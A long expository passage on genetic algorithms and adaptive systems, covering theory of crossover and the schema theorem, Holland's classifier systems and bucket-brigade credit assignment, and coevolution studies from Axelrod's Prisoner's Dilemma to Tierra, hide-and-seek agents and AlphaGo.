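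Crossover can sometimes overcome a misleading score. Mitchell and colleagues give a function of four bits in which 1100 and 0011 both score 5 and 1111 scores 9. Changing any single bit of 1100 or 0011 doesn't raise the score, so a hill climber that accepts only improvements gets stuck there. Crossover can combine the first half of 1100 with the second half of 0011 to give 1111 in one step. A hill climber that also accepts equal scores can reach 1111 in two steps, for example by going through 1101, which also scores 5. Novelty search deals with misleading scores in another way, by selecting candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones.

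### Price's equation and the missing link to better offspring

The schema theorem predicts only one generation ahead, a limit that White thinks later theorems overcome. It also does not predict whether any strings that match a schema will be better than their parents. Altenberg (1995) argues in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* that the theorem therefore has no implications for how well a genetic algorithm is performing.

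He gives the example of a fitness function in which one string, the "needle", has a high score and all the others have the same low score. If the population already contains the needle, schemas that match it have above-average scores and spread, as the theorem predicts. But crossing the needle with other strings mostly produces more low-scoring strings, so the spread of these schemas does not improve the search.

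Altenberg expressed the problem mathematically with an equation that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. Choose any measurable property of a string. For each pair of parents, let z be the average value of that property among their offspring, and let w be the pair's rate of reproduction relative to the average pair. Then:

average value in the next generation = average of z without selection + Cov(z, w)

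Cov stands for covariance, which is positive if the pairs that reproduce most also tend to have offspring with more of the property. If the property is membership in a schema, the equation leads to the schema theorem. If the property is a score above some high threshold, the equation describes whether the search is producing better strings. The two covariances are independent, so a schema can spread while the search makes no progress. A genetic algorithm can outperform random search only if high-scoring parents tend to have high-scoring offspring.

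Altenberg himself replied to this objection. When he applied Price's equation to crossover, schemas reappeared in complementary pairs, with one part of the string coming from each parent. Crossover increases the share of high-scoring strings if high-scoring parts tend to combine into high-scoring strings. This makes the building block hypothesis a condition that only some problems meet.

However, the building blocks need not be short. Stephens and Waelbroeck (2000) used an exact equation in *Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks* to show how crossover builds fit schemas from smaller fit ones. They found no general preference for short schemas with few fixed positions.

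### The no-free-lunch theorem

Holland wanted an adaptive plan that would do well in a wide range of environments. David Wolpert and William Macready showed in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that all searches that never repeat a candidate perform equally well when averaged over all possible fitness functions on a finite set of candidates. A plan that does better than another such search in some environments must therefore do worse in others.

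A case with three candidates, each scoring either 0 or 1, shows why. There are eight possible fitness functions. If a search tests the first candidate and gets a 1, four functions are still possible. The second candidate scores 1 in two of them, and so does the third, so there is no reason to prefer either. If all functions are equally likely, past scores give no information about untested candidates, however many there are. Genetic algorithms often test the same string more than once, which wastes evaluations.

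The usual reply is that people do not choose their problems at random from all possible functions. Almost all of those functions are lists of scores with no pattern, but in many practical problems similar candidates have similar scores. Altenberg similarly argues that crossover and mutation can beat random search only if they incorporate some knowledge of the fitness function, whether or not the designer put it there deliberately. The theorem rules out the claim that crossover is superior in general, but not the narrower claim that it suits problems with a particular structure. Anyone who makes the narrower claim has to say what that structure is.

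### Jones's crossover test

Even when crossover speeds up a search, the reason may not be that it combines good parts. Crossover also changes many bits at once, and a large random change can help a search escape from a poor solution. In *Crossover, Macromutation, and Population-based Search*, Jones proposed separating these effects by running the program as usual but replacing the second parent with a new random string.

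The offspring still changes substantially, but it inherits nothing from a second successful candidate. If the search does just as well this way, its success does not depend on exchanging useful parts. Jones called the procedure "headless chicken" crossover, and on some problems it matched or outperformed ordinary crossover.

Peter Angeline obtained a similar result in *Subtree Crossover* (1997) for genetic programming, where candidates are programs represented as trees and crossover swaps their branches. He tried two versions of the test, and both performed at least as well as standard crossover. He concluded that swapping branches is better understood as a large mutation limited by what the population contains.

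That limit makes it harder to interpret the opposite result, in which the random parent does worse. Ordinary crossover never changes a bit that is the same in both parents, so its changes become smaller as the population becomes more uniform. A random parent differs from the other parent on about half the bits throughout the run, so it may do worse because its changes are too large. The test is therefore better at showing that recombination is unnecessary than at proving that it caused a success.

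### Problems on which crossover provably helps

Mathematical proofs can show, without relying on a sample of runs, that crossover helps. In *A building-block Royal Road where crossover is provably essential*, Watson and Jansen constructed a function that a genetic algorithm with two-point crossover solves in polynomial time on average, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the string length. Neither a hill climber that uses mutation nor a population without crossover can solve it in polynomial time.

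It is easier to prove that crossover is necessary on a problem designed for the purpose. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) gives a problem that requires random generation, mutation and recombination, but mutation in that problem cannot change one of a candidate's two coordinates. Results on standard test functions are more informative. Dirk Sudholt's *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms* (2014) shows that on OneMax, which counts the ones in a string, adding uniform crossover to standard mutation makes a search at least twice as fast as any evolutionary algorithm that uses only standard mutation, ignoring minor terms in the running time.

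Crossover can help far more on a function called Jump, which scores strings of n bits. The score rises with the number of ones until only k zeros remain. Adding more ones then lowers the score, except that the string of all ones has the highest score. A typical search that uses only mutation has to flip the last k zeros in one step. If each bit flips with probability 1/n, this takes on the order of n<sup>k</sup> attempts, or about 260 million for 100 bits and a gap of 4.

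Crossover can combine two strings that are stuck at the edge of the gap. If each string has four zeros and none are in the same place, the strings differ in eight positions, and uniform crossover has a 1 in 256 chance of picking the 1 at all eight. It is hard to keep parents this different in the population. The earliest proof, by Jansen and Wegener, required crossover to be extremely rare so that mutation had time to create variety. For standard algorithms with realistic crossover rates, later proofs showed a speedup over mutation alone of only about a factor of n.

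In *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms*, Opris and Antipov (2026) proved a much larger gain for an algorithm that mates the two most different strings in its population. With a suitable population size, the expected time is at most on the order of k × 4<sup>k</sup> × n × log n. For 100 bits and a gap of 4, this expression is about 680,000, compared with 100 million for n<sup>k</sup>, though both leave out constant factors. In this algorithm, mutation increases the greatest distance between strings, and crossover creates more pairs that are equally far apart, so variety is harder to lose. Researchers had generally believed that crossover reduces variety or leaves it unchanged.

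A search on Jump ends after one successful crossover, but most practical searches need many improvements. Lengler and Offermann (2025), in *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover*, point out that crossover uses up the variety it depends on. When an offspring replaces one parent, its expected distance from the remaining parent is half the distance between the two parents. Their algorithm reduces this loss by keeping only a few of crossover's changes, chosen at random, provided the score still improves.

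They tested it on LeadingOnes, which counts the ones before the first zero and so requires a long series of improvements. They proved that the algorithm needs at most on the order of n<sup>5/3</sup> × (log n)<sup>2/3</sup> evaluations, while standard genetic algorithms need on the order of n<sup>2</sup>. In simulations on several other functions, it was competitive but did not beat every alternative.

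A proof that crossover helps does not always support the building block hypothesis. The (1+(λ,λ)) GA, for example, keeps only one string. It creates several mutants, picks the best, and crosses it with the original to filter out harmful mutations. *Asymptotical Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) GA Escape Time from Local Optima* (2026) gives an upper bound on the running time for Jump in which the exponent of n is (k + 1)/2, compared with k for many mutation-based algorithms. Crossover produces a large gain here, but the algorithm never combines parts found separately in different candidates.

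### Where new solutions come from

Recombination can produce new solutions when a population contains different partial solutions and the problem rewards combining them, but it does not explain where the partial solutions come from. In the Royal Road experiments, they came from random starting strings and mutation. The algorithm still found the best string without crossover.

Recombination isn't necessary for a surprising result either, since the search that found the elbow gait did not use it. Like the genetic algorithms, that search had a source of variation, a score for each result and a rule for what to keep. That rule may deserve more attention than it gets in Holland's hypothesis. Random-mutation hill climbing succeeded on R1 because it kept changes that brought no immediate gain. The gait search kept a separate place for each type of gait, so an unusual gait could survive long enough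 to improve even if other types were faster.

Holland's explanation is best treated as a hypothesis to test for each search. Rerunning the search without crossover, and again with randomly generated second parents, can show whether the discovery depended on combining parts from different candidates.

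## How credit reaches the rules that prepared a success

The genetic algorithms described so far gave each candidate a single score. But many strategies are long sequences of actions in which only the last action brings a reward. If a program strengthens only that action, it will lose the earlier steps that the strategy depends on. Deciding which earlier steps deserve credit for a later reward is called credit assignment. The same problem arises in assigning blame. Grefenstette (1988) points out in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* that the move just before checkmate is not usually the one that lost the game.

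One approach is to score a complete list of rules as a single candidate. The program LS-1 learned to play poker this way, but it could not directly identify which rules on a list were good. Holland scored individual rules instead. His classifier system is a population of competing if-then rules, each with a score called its strength. A strategy in this system is a group of rules that work together, so the genetic algorithm has to produce a useful mix of rules rather than one best string.

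### One cycle of a classifier system

Each rule has a condition and an action, both written as short strings. A # in a condition matches either value at that position, like the asterisk in a schema. Bull's *Learning Classifier Systems* describes the standard form of Holland's system, which repeats the following steps.

1. Turn the state of the environment into a binary message and put it on a message list, the system's short-term memory.
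2. Compare every rule's condition with the messages on the list. The condition `1#1` matches both 101 and 111.
3. Compute a bid for every matching rule. Stronger rules bid more, and so do rules with more fixed positions.
4. Choose winners according to their bids and put their messages on the list for the next cycle. Some messages also cause an action outside the system, such as opening a valve.
5. Subtract each winner's bid from its strength, and pay the bid to the rules whose messages the winner matched. Add any reward from the environment.
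6. From time to time, run a genetic algorithm that uses strong rules as parents and replaces weak rules with their offspring.

One rule's message can trigger another rule, so a chain of rules can carry out a plan. The payments in step 5 are meant to keep such a chain together.

### The bucket brigade

Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, compares each rule to a middleman, who buys from suppliers and sells to consumers. A rule pays its bid to the rules that activated it, then collects the bids of the rules it activates. It survives only if it takes in at least as much as it pays out. The environment is the final consumer, because its rewards are the only new income. If s is a rule's strength, r the number of fixed positions in its condition and c a small constant such as 1/8, then:

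bid = c × r × s

new strength = s − bid + bids received from the next rules + any reward

Suppose three rules always fire in sequence. Each starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength, and the last rule earns a reward of 50. On the first pass, the last rule gives up 10 and receives 50, so it rises to 140. The other two each give up 10 and receive 10. On the second pass, the last rule bids 14, so the middle rule gains 4. The first rule gains nothing until the third pass, when the middle rule bids 10.4.

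| Passes | First rule | Middle rule | Last rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| 10 | 128.1 | 205.6 | 360.5 |
| 50 | 455.3 | 486.5 | 497.9 |

All three strengths approach 500. The last rule stops gaining strength when its bid, a tenth of its strength, equals the reward of 50. Each earlier rule stops gaining when its bid equals that of the next rule. Grefenstette proved that this holds for a chain of any length if all the rules bid the same fraction of their strength and only the last one receives a reward.

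The procedure needs no record of the sequence, because each transfer of strength involves only rules that were active one step apart. The first rule still ends up as strong as the one that earned the reward.

### Default hierarchies and internal models

Holland expected the bidding to organize rules into default hierarchies, in which general rules cover most situations and more specific rules handle the exceptions. An artificial frog might have one rule to snap at any small moving object and another to leave the object alone if it has yellow and black stripes. The general rule is often wrong, but the frog does better with it than with no rule.

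The exception has more fixed positions, so at equal strength it bids more and wins when both rules match. By winning, it also keeps the general rule from losing strength on an action that would have earned little. Holland argued that a system could therefore start with a few rough rules and refine them, using fewer rules than it would need to cover every case in detail.

The exception may not keep its higher bid, because the rules' strengths change as they bid and earn rewards. Suppose a correct action earns 50, the general rule bids 5% of its strength and the exception bids 10%. If neither made mistakes, their strengths would settle at 1,000 and 500, and both would bid 50. Over time, the exception outbids the general rule only if the general rule still makes mistakes.

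Holland thought of these hierarchies as internal models, which an adaptive system uses to predict its environment. A condition with free positions treats many states of the world as one, so a set of conditions sorts states into classes, such as "moving object" and "stationary object". Other rules specify which class follows which. Forrest and Mitchell explain that such a model is valid if it is a homomorphism, meaning that applying the model's rule to the class of the present state gives the class of the world's next state. When a prediction fails, the system can split a class into narrower ones.

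Holland also claimed that competition between rules lets a system handle new situations without losing what it has learned. Strong rules win in familiar situations, so new rules do no harm there. In Holland's words, they "wait gracefully in the wings as hypotheses about what to do" when something unfamiliar happens. But the population has a fixed size, and the genetic algorithm removes weak rules to make room for new ones. A rule for a rare event may receive too little credit to survive until the event happens again.

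### A gas pipeline controller

David Goldberg, a civil engineer and one of Holland's doctoral students, tested a classifier system on a simulated gas pipeline. *Computer-Aided Gas Pipeline Operation Using Genetic Algorithms and Rule Learning* (Goldberg, 1983) quotes an engineer who wrote in 1955 that no computer in the foreseeable future would perform an operation its designer had not anticipated. Goldberg wanted a controller that could learn to handle conditions nobody had programmed it for.

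The simulated pipeline was about 95 miles long, and demand in winter was twice that in summer. Every hour the system received a 16-bit message with rough readings of pressure, flow, temperature, time of day and season. It chose one of four rates of inflow and earned points for keeping the pressure within suitable limits. It started with 40 random rules. In later runs it had 60, including 20 for reporting leaks, which the readings did not show directly.

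Goldberg ran four pairs of simulations, each with and without the genetic algorithm. In every pair, the version with the genetic algorithm earned more points, and both versions outperformed random choices. One of the best rules the genetic algorithm found was to set the inflow to its maximum when the inlet pressure was low. Without the genetic algorithm, the system could only choose among its original rules, and the best of these were odd combinations of conditions.

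In one of the leak runs without the genetic algorithm, the system detected a high percentage of leaks but raised more false alarms than random choice. The matching run with the genetic algorithm produced a small default hierarchy. Its general rule always reported no leak, and an exception reported a leak when pressure was low and falling very fast. Goldberg considered this exception the ideal rule for the simulated leaks. It was not in the starting population and nobody had programmed it, although an engineer could easily have written it.

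The other leak run with the genetic algorithm did not find this rule. None of its starting rules had a condition for very fast pressure loss, and producing one would have taken a mutation or a crossover at exactly the right place. Goldberg blamed the small population, which he had chosen to limit the computing time on an Apple II.

Goldberg gave the system 12 points for detecting a leak, compared with at most 6 for normal operation, so that the leak rule would survive even though leaks were relatively rare. The experiment showed that a classifier system could discover useful rules. But because Goldberg also awarded points every hour, it barely tested whether the bucket brigade could carry credit back through a long sequence.

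### Where the bucket brigade fell short

In a long chain, credit moves back only one rule per pass. With the numbers used above, the first of ten rules would gain nothing until the tenth pass, and its gain would then be 0.00000004. The rule would need nearly a hundred passes to get halfway to its final strength. Until then, the genetic algorithm might delete it as no better than an untested rule.

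Holland expected credit to reach early rules through general rules that stay active throughout a plan. His example is a "going home" rule that is active from the start of the trip until arrival. The reward at the end strengthens this rule, so on the next trip it makes a higher bid, which goes to the rule that activated it. That early rule therefore gains strength on the second trip, however many steps separate it from the reward.

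Experiments gave this idea only limited support. Grefenstette tested classifier systems on a task with eight decisions and a reward of up to 1,000 at the end. Random choices earned 250 on average, and a system using the bucket brigade earned 468. A system using profit sharing, which gives every rule that fired on the way a share of the reward once it arrives, earned 632. Grefenstette cautioned that the results depended on many settings that nobody yet knew how to tune. But the results agreed with earlier studies, in which classifier systems had trouble with chains of similar length unless researchers added specially designed bridging rules.

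Profit sharing also has drawbacks. The program must record which rules fired and where each attempt begins and ends, and the method may not suit systems in which many rules fire in parallel.

Over-general rules caused a different failure, which Grefenstette demonstrated with a small game that had two starting positions. From the first, the best result was worth 1,000. From the second, a safe move led to 300 and a bad move to 0. The same rule made the final move to both 1,000 and 0, because its condition did not distinguish the two positions. Its strength settled at 531, a mixture of its successes and failures.

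The rule for the bad move collected bids based on this mixed strength and reached a strength of 644, while the rule for the safe move reached 300. The system therefore preferred the move that earned nothing. It had rewarded that move for leading to a position where a successful rule could fire, whether or not the rule would succeed there. Out of a possible 650 points per game, the bucket brigade averaged 526 and profit sharing averaged 628.

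A parasitic rule can also collect payment by posting a message that a successful rule needs, without helping to create the situation in which that rule can act. Holland argued that such a rule usually goes broke, because it pays its own bid and then often receives nothing because the successful rule does not fire. He left aside the case in which the parasite fires at the same time as a rule that does prepare the situation. The payment formula then splits the successful rule's bid equally between them, so the useful rule receives only half.

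### Wilson's accuracy-based system

Bull reports that researchers found it hard to get the performance Holland had envisaged from his full system. In 1994 Stewart Wilson introduced a simpler version called ZCS, which has no message list and no bidding. All the matching rules that recommend the chosen action form an action set, and each set passes credit back to the previous one. Rules can no longer gain credit by posting messages, which removes the kind of parasite Holland described.

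Wilson's next system, XCS, followed in 1995 and changed the fitness function for rules. In Holland's standard system, strength measures how much a rule earns, and the genetic algorithm favours rules that earn a lot. A rule that earns 1,000 half the time and nothing otherwise therefore looks as good as one that always earns 500. XCS gives each rule a prediction p of its payoff and bases its fitness on how accurate that prediction is. After a payoff P, the program makes these updates, where β is a small learning rate:

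1. Move the rule's average error e towards the latest error: e becomes e + β × (|P − p| − e).
2. Move the prediction towards the payoff: p becomes p + β × (P − p).
3. Set the rule's accuracy to 1 if e is below a tolerance e<sub>0</sub>, and otherwise to α × (e<sub>0</sub>/e)<sup>v</sup>, where α and v are constants.
4. Divide this accuracy by the total for all rules in the action set, and move the rule's fitness towards the result.

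Both rules in the example would predict about 500, but the unreliable one would have an average error of about 500. With a tolerance of 10, α = 0.1 and v = 5, its accuracy would be about 3 in 10 billion, compared with 1 for the reliable rule. A rule can be fit because it correctly predicts a low payoff, but XCS still uses the predictions to choose actions.

XCS also picks parents from within a single action set, so a rule for a low-reward situation does not have to compete for offspring with rules for high-reward ones. Its deletion method is meant to keep the number of rules balanced across situations. This better protects the specialized knowledge that Holland wanted his systems to keep. Bull calls the results "impressive", and most applications in the book he was introducing use XCS.

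Basing a rule's fitness on accuracy does not solve the problem of long chains. XCS updates each action set using the best prediction for the next state, so credit still moves back one step at a time. According to Bull, the first classifier system, which Holland built with Judith Reitman in 1978, already based a rule's fitness essentially on how accurately it predicted reward. Holland dropped this approach in the standard version.

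### The relation to temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning is a family of methods that improve a prediction by comparing it with a later prediction, without waiting for the outcome. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, uses the example of a forecaster who predicts Saturday's weather every day of the week. If the chance of rain is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, the method immediately raises its predictions for days like Monday. The simplest version, TD(0), changes a prediction P as follows, where a is the learning rate:

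new P = P + a × (next P − P)

In a chain of rules that all bid the same fraction b of their strength, the bucket brigade changes every rule but the last in the same way:

new s = s + b × (next s − s)

On the second pass of the worked example, the middle rule's strength rose by 0.1 × (140 − 100), or 4. A rule's strength therefore acts as a prediction of the eventual reward, multiplied by a constant. In both methods, an external reward sets the value of the last step.

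According to Sutton, the most important difference is which predecessor each method credits. The bucket brigade credits the rules whose messages activated the next rule, while temporal-difference methods credit whatever came immediately before in time. The methods Sutton analysed also attach predictions to states of the environment, while the bucket brigade attaches strengths to rules, and one rule can apply in many states. Rules with different numbers of fixed positions bid different fractions of their strength, so the two formulas no longer match exactly. Strength also determines which rules act and which become parents, whereas Sutton studied prediction separately and proved that his methods converge in some important cases.

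Temporal-difference methods can also pass credit back faster. In the general version, TD(λ), each new difference corrects earlier predictions as well, with a weight of λ<sup>k</sup> for a prediction k steps back. If λ is 0.9, a prediction ten steps back immediately gets about 35% of the correction. The bucket brigade corresponds to TD(0), which corrects only the most recent prediction.

Forrest and Mitchell say that the bucket brigade, combined with a genetic algorithm, "presaged" many ideas in modern reinforcement learning, notably temporal-difference methods. The bucket brigade came earlier and resembled these methods, but that does not show that they came from it. Sutton says that the bucket brigade and temporal-difference methods both borrowed their key idea from Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its evaluation of each position to agree with its evaluation of the next.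 Holland also credited Samuel. Sutton's paper lists the bucket brigade among earlier uses of temporal-difference learning, alongside his own work from 1983 and 1984, so he knew of it by the time he developed the general theory.

The documented history therefore supports a common origin in Samuel's work, but not a direct influence of Holland on Sutton. There is clearer evidence that reinforcement learning influenced later classifier systems. Wilson's ZCS reduces credit by a fixed factor at each step back, a technique from temporal-difference learning that favours shorter solutions. XCS uses a form of Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989.

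## Strategies that arise when agents adapt to one another

In Goldberg's simulated pipeline, a good rule kept working because the pipeline did not adapt to the rules that controlled it. When an agent's score depends on what other agents do, one agent's better strategy gives the others a new problem to solve, even if the fitness function never changes. This mutual adaptation is called coevolution.

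### Fixed and changing opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a genetic algorithm on both kinds of problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets none. Defecting always earns a player more points in a single round, but two players who meet repeatedly can do better by cooperating.

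Axelrod had earlier held two computer tournaments for the repeated game. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, won both. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out that only a report survives from the first tournament, and that the programs submitted to the second survive but the final code that ran it does not.

For the genetic algorithm, Axelrod considered strategies that respond to the previous three moves. Each move has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 histories, and a string of 64 letters (C or D) can specify a response to each. Six more letters supply an imaginary history for the start of the game. The 70 letters allow 2<sup>70</sup> strings, or about 10<sup>21</sup>.

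In the first experiment, every string played 151-move games against eight entries from the second tournament. These eight accounted for 98% of the variation in tournament scores. Axelrod started with 20 random strings, ran the search for 50 generations, and repeated this 40 times. Most populations came to behave like tit for tat, matching its choices 95% of the time. In 11 runs, however, the median strategy scored at least 450, compared with 428 for tit for tat.

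The better strategies broke the rule that had seemed most important in the tournaments, which was never to defect first. They defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, then used the opponent's response to tell whether they could exploit it. With most opponents they went back to cooperating. They gained enough from one exploitable opponent to make up for slightly less cooperation with two others. None of the tournament entries had managed this, and Axelrod had not thought an evolutionary search could do much better than tit for tat.

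He did not conclude that these strategies were better in general. They had adapted to eight opponents that never changed, and would probably do worse elsewhere. In a population where unsuccessful strategies die out, the opponent they exploited would become rarer, and their advantage would disappear with it.

The experiment also gave some support to crossover. When each offspring had two parents, 11 of 40 runs did substantially better than tit for tat, compared with five when it had only one. Axelrod reported the difference as significant at the 5% level, using a one-tailed chi-squared test. Fisher's exact test, which is safer for small counts, gives a probability of about 8%, so the evidence is weak. Axelrod did not try random second parents, a comparison Jones later proposed.

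In a separate set of ten runs, the 20 strategies played each other. Cooperation declined at first, because few of the random strategies responded to what their opponents did, and defecting is the best reply to an unresponsive opponent. After 10 to 20 generations, strategies that returned cooperation began to spread, and both cooperation and average scores rose.

The same scoring rule can punish cooperation at first and reward it later. Suppose, as a simplified case, that 19 strategies always defect and one plays tit for tat. Over 151 moves, tit for tat averages 150 points per game and the defectors average just over 151. If a second strategy switches to tit for tat, the two cooperate whenever they meet and earn 453 points each. Their average rises to about 166 while the defectors still average about 151, so tit for tat goes from the worst strategy in the population to the best without changing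 how it plays.

Later searches found other ways to exploit the presence of similar strategies. *Sophisticated IPD strategies beat simple ones* (2017) describes two studies that trained strategies with genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimization, another population-based search. In one study, some strategies developed a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves that allowed copies of the same strategy to recognize each other and cooperate. They could then defect against all other strategies, which helped them resist invasion.

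### Complex adaptive systems and emergence

Holland thought that many important systems worked this way. *Echoing Emergence* (Holland, 1993) lists economies, ecologies, immune systems, embryos, nervous systems and computer networks. He and his colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, called such systems complex adaptive systems.

Complex adaptive systems have no universally accepted formal definition, but Forrest and Mitchell report a consensus on some basic properties. The systems have many adaptive components that interact nonlinearly, meaning that their combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects. They also form patterns at several scales of space and time, often with one inside another.

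Another agreed property is emergence, in the modest sense that interactions produce a pattern not written into any one component's rules. The recovery of cooperation in Axelrod's population is emergent in this sense because no string contained an instruction about the population as a whole. Explaining the recovery still requires working out who plays whom and what they score, because calling it emergent only classifies it.

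Holland's view that a system in stable equilibrium is essentially dead also makes more sense in this setting. If an agent's best strategy depends on the other agents' strategies, and those are still changing, there may be no final optimum. Holland expected complex adaptive systems to show "perpetual novelty" rather than settle on a few highly adapted types. But agents that adapt to each other can still reach an equilibrium. In the simplified case above, a population of 20 defectors is stable against a single tit-for-tat player, because that player scores lower than the defectors.

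### Echo

Holland designed the Echo model after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann asked for an illustration of how natural selection creates complex structures. *The Ecology of Echo*, by Hraber, Jones and Forrest, describes the model's world as a grid of sites that produce a few types of resource, each represented by a letter. Agents' genes are made of the same letters. An agent reproduces once it has collected enough letters to copy its genes, so Echo needs no separate fitness function.

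In Holland's model, an agent's genes include tags, which other agents can detect, and conditions, which are hidden from them. One agent attacks another if its combat condition matches the beginning of the other's tag. The winner takes all of the loser's resources, including the letters in its genes. Two agents trade only if each one's trading condition matches the other's tag. Agents may also mate, exchanging genes through crossover. Holland gave the example of a small ecology in which flies attack caterpillars, ants attack the flies, and caterpillars trade with the ants.

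Because agents respond to tags, an agent can benefit from having a misleading one. It can have the tag of a dangerous type without being disposed to fight. It can also enter a trade with nothing to spare and receive resources without giving any. Forrest and Mitchell write that Echo agents sometimes discovered mimicry and used it to deceive competitors. "Deceive" here means only that a tag caused another agent to act in a way that benefited the tag's owner. Hraber and colleagues explain how the rules make mimicry possible, but they do not report a measured case.

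Hraber and colleagues also compared Echo with real ecosystems. The number of species on an island typically grows in proportion to its area raised to a power of about 0.25. Larger Echo worlds also had more species, counting each distinct set of genes as a species, but the exponent was 0.93 after 10,000 cycles. In a neutral version, where chance rather than tags decided which agents interacted and how, it was 0.70. Tags therefore affected the exponent, but larger worlds had more species even without their influence, and the neutral version was closer to real islands.

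### The artificial stock market

The Santa Fe artificial stock market applied the same approach to finance. In *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market*, Arthur, Holland and colleagues (1996) argued that traders cannot simply deduce what a share will be worth, because its price depends on what other traders expect, and those traders' expectations depend on what they think everyone else expects.

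Each simulated trader had several rules for forecasting prices under particular market conditions. Traders relied on the rules that had been most accurate, and a genetic algorithm occasionally replaced the poor ones. When the algorithm ran about once every 1,000 trading periods, the market settled close to the equilibrium of standard theory, which assumes perfectly rational investors. When it ran about once every 250 periods instead, traders began to use rules based on past price trends, and temporary bubbles and crashes appeared.

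When many traders use a rule that predicts rising prices, their purchases push the price up and can make the rule accurate. The rule stops working when enough of them sell. Arthur's *Complexity in Economic and Financial Markets* describes the result as an ecology of expectations that evolve together and may never stop changing.

Forrest and Mitchell call models like these exploratory because researchers use them to investigate mechanisms rather than to make detailed predictions. The market model shows that bubbles can arise among traders who are only trying to forecast accurately. Real bubbles may have a different cause, since another mechanism might produce the same pattern, as the neutral version of Echo did. It is also often unclear what a part of such a model represents. Hraber and colleagues give the example of immune system models that represent molecules as strings of bits, although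 nobody can say what a single bit corresponds to.

### Parasites in Tierra and misleading robots

In 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a virtual computer in which small programs competed for memory and processing time. The programs reproduced by copying their own instructions, and occasional errors made some copies different. Ray did not score them on any task. Lehman and colleagues report that Ray expected to spend years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

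Ray's original program had 80 instructions, including a procedure for copying itself. Programs could find and run code in their neighbours. Some lost the copying procedure and used a neighbour's instead. These parasites needed only 45 instructions, so they reproduced faster, but they could not survive without hosts. As parasites became common, hosts that could resist them gained an advantage.

Other programs, called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites in turn. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying procedure, the procedure took control of the parasite's processing time and used it to copy the hyper-parasite. After the parasites died out, programs appeared that could reproduce only by cooperating with their neighbours, followed by cheaters that exploited this cooperation. Each type succeeded because of the programs already there. Ray had allowed programs to run each other's code,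 but he had not written a parasite or any of its successors.

Sara Mitri and her colleagues saw similar effects in real and simulated robots. The robots earned points for finding food and avoiding poison, which looked alike from a distance, and each could turn on a blue light visible to the others. Lehman and colleagues describe populations in which robots learned to treat blue light as a sign of food, and competitors then evolved to turn on their lights near the poison.

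In other experiments, the researchers expected competing robots to keep their lights off near food. Some instead turned their lights on after finding food but moved behind it, where others could not see them. This last detail comes from a personal communication, so it is weaker evidence than the published experiments. Selection favoured any behaviour that left other robots with less food.

### Hide-and-seek

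Learning agents can produce the same kind of sequence without genes or reproduction. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. Hiders received a reward while all of them were out of sight and a penalty if a seeker saw any of them. Seekers received the opposite. Agents could move boxes and ramps or lock them in place, and the seekers had to wait at the start while the hiders prepared.

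Over hundreds of millions of games, the teams went through six stages:

1. Seekers learned to chase the hiders, who learned to run away.
2. Hiders built shelters by moving boxes into place and locking them.
3. Seekers used ramps to climb over the walls.
4. Hiders locked the ramps or took them into the shelter.
5. Seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then rode the box to the shelter.
6. Hiders locked all the boxes as well as the ramps before the seekers could move.

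The researchers had not known that their environment allowed box riding. An agent moved by applying a force to itself, which it could do even when it was not standing on the floor, so a seeker on top of a box could hold on to it and move both together. In some other runs, hiders exploited faults in the simulated physics to push ramps out of the arena.

The agents received no reward specifically for using boxes, ramps or shelters, so the pressure to use them came from the other team. When the researchers instead rewarded agents without opponents for exploring unfamiliar situations, the agents behaved much less purposefully. But the designers had chosen objects that suited building and climbing, so the experiment shows that competition can lead agents to discover the uses of such objects, not that it would lead to tool use in any environment.

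### AlphaGo and self-play

In self-play, a program trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, made the best-known unexpected move by such a program in March 2016, in a match against the champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would rarely play at that stage. Its model of human play estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at about one in 10,000. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won that game and went on to win the match 4–1.

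It is hard to say how much of move 37 came from self-play, because AlphaGo had first learned from about 30 million positions in human games and it searched through possible continuations before every move. Stronger evidence of what self-play could do came in 2017 from AlphaGo Zero, which started with random play and used no human games. It beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none, as Silver and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

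Human players changed too. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. The players' decisions improved markedly after programs surpassed humans. They also made more moves with no precedent in the records, and these moves were better than earlier novel moves. The study used a Go program to judge quality, so some of the measured improvement may reflect imitation of how programs play. Even so, the timing is good evidence that programs like AlphaGo had found ideas that professionals could use.

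### Cycles and stalls

Coevolution does not guarantee progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that adapts only to its latest opponent can move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. It wins after every change but never becomes harder to beat. More complex games can contain similar loops, and an agent's score against its current rivals will not reveal them. One remedy is to keep testing agents against earlier opponents.

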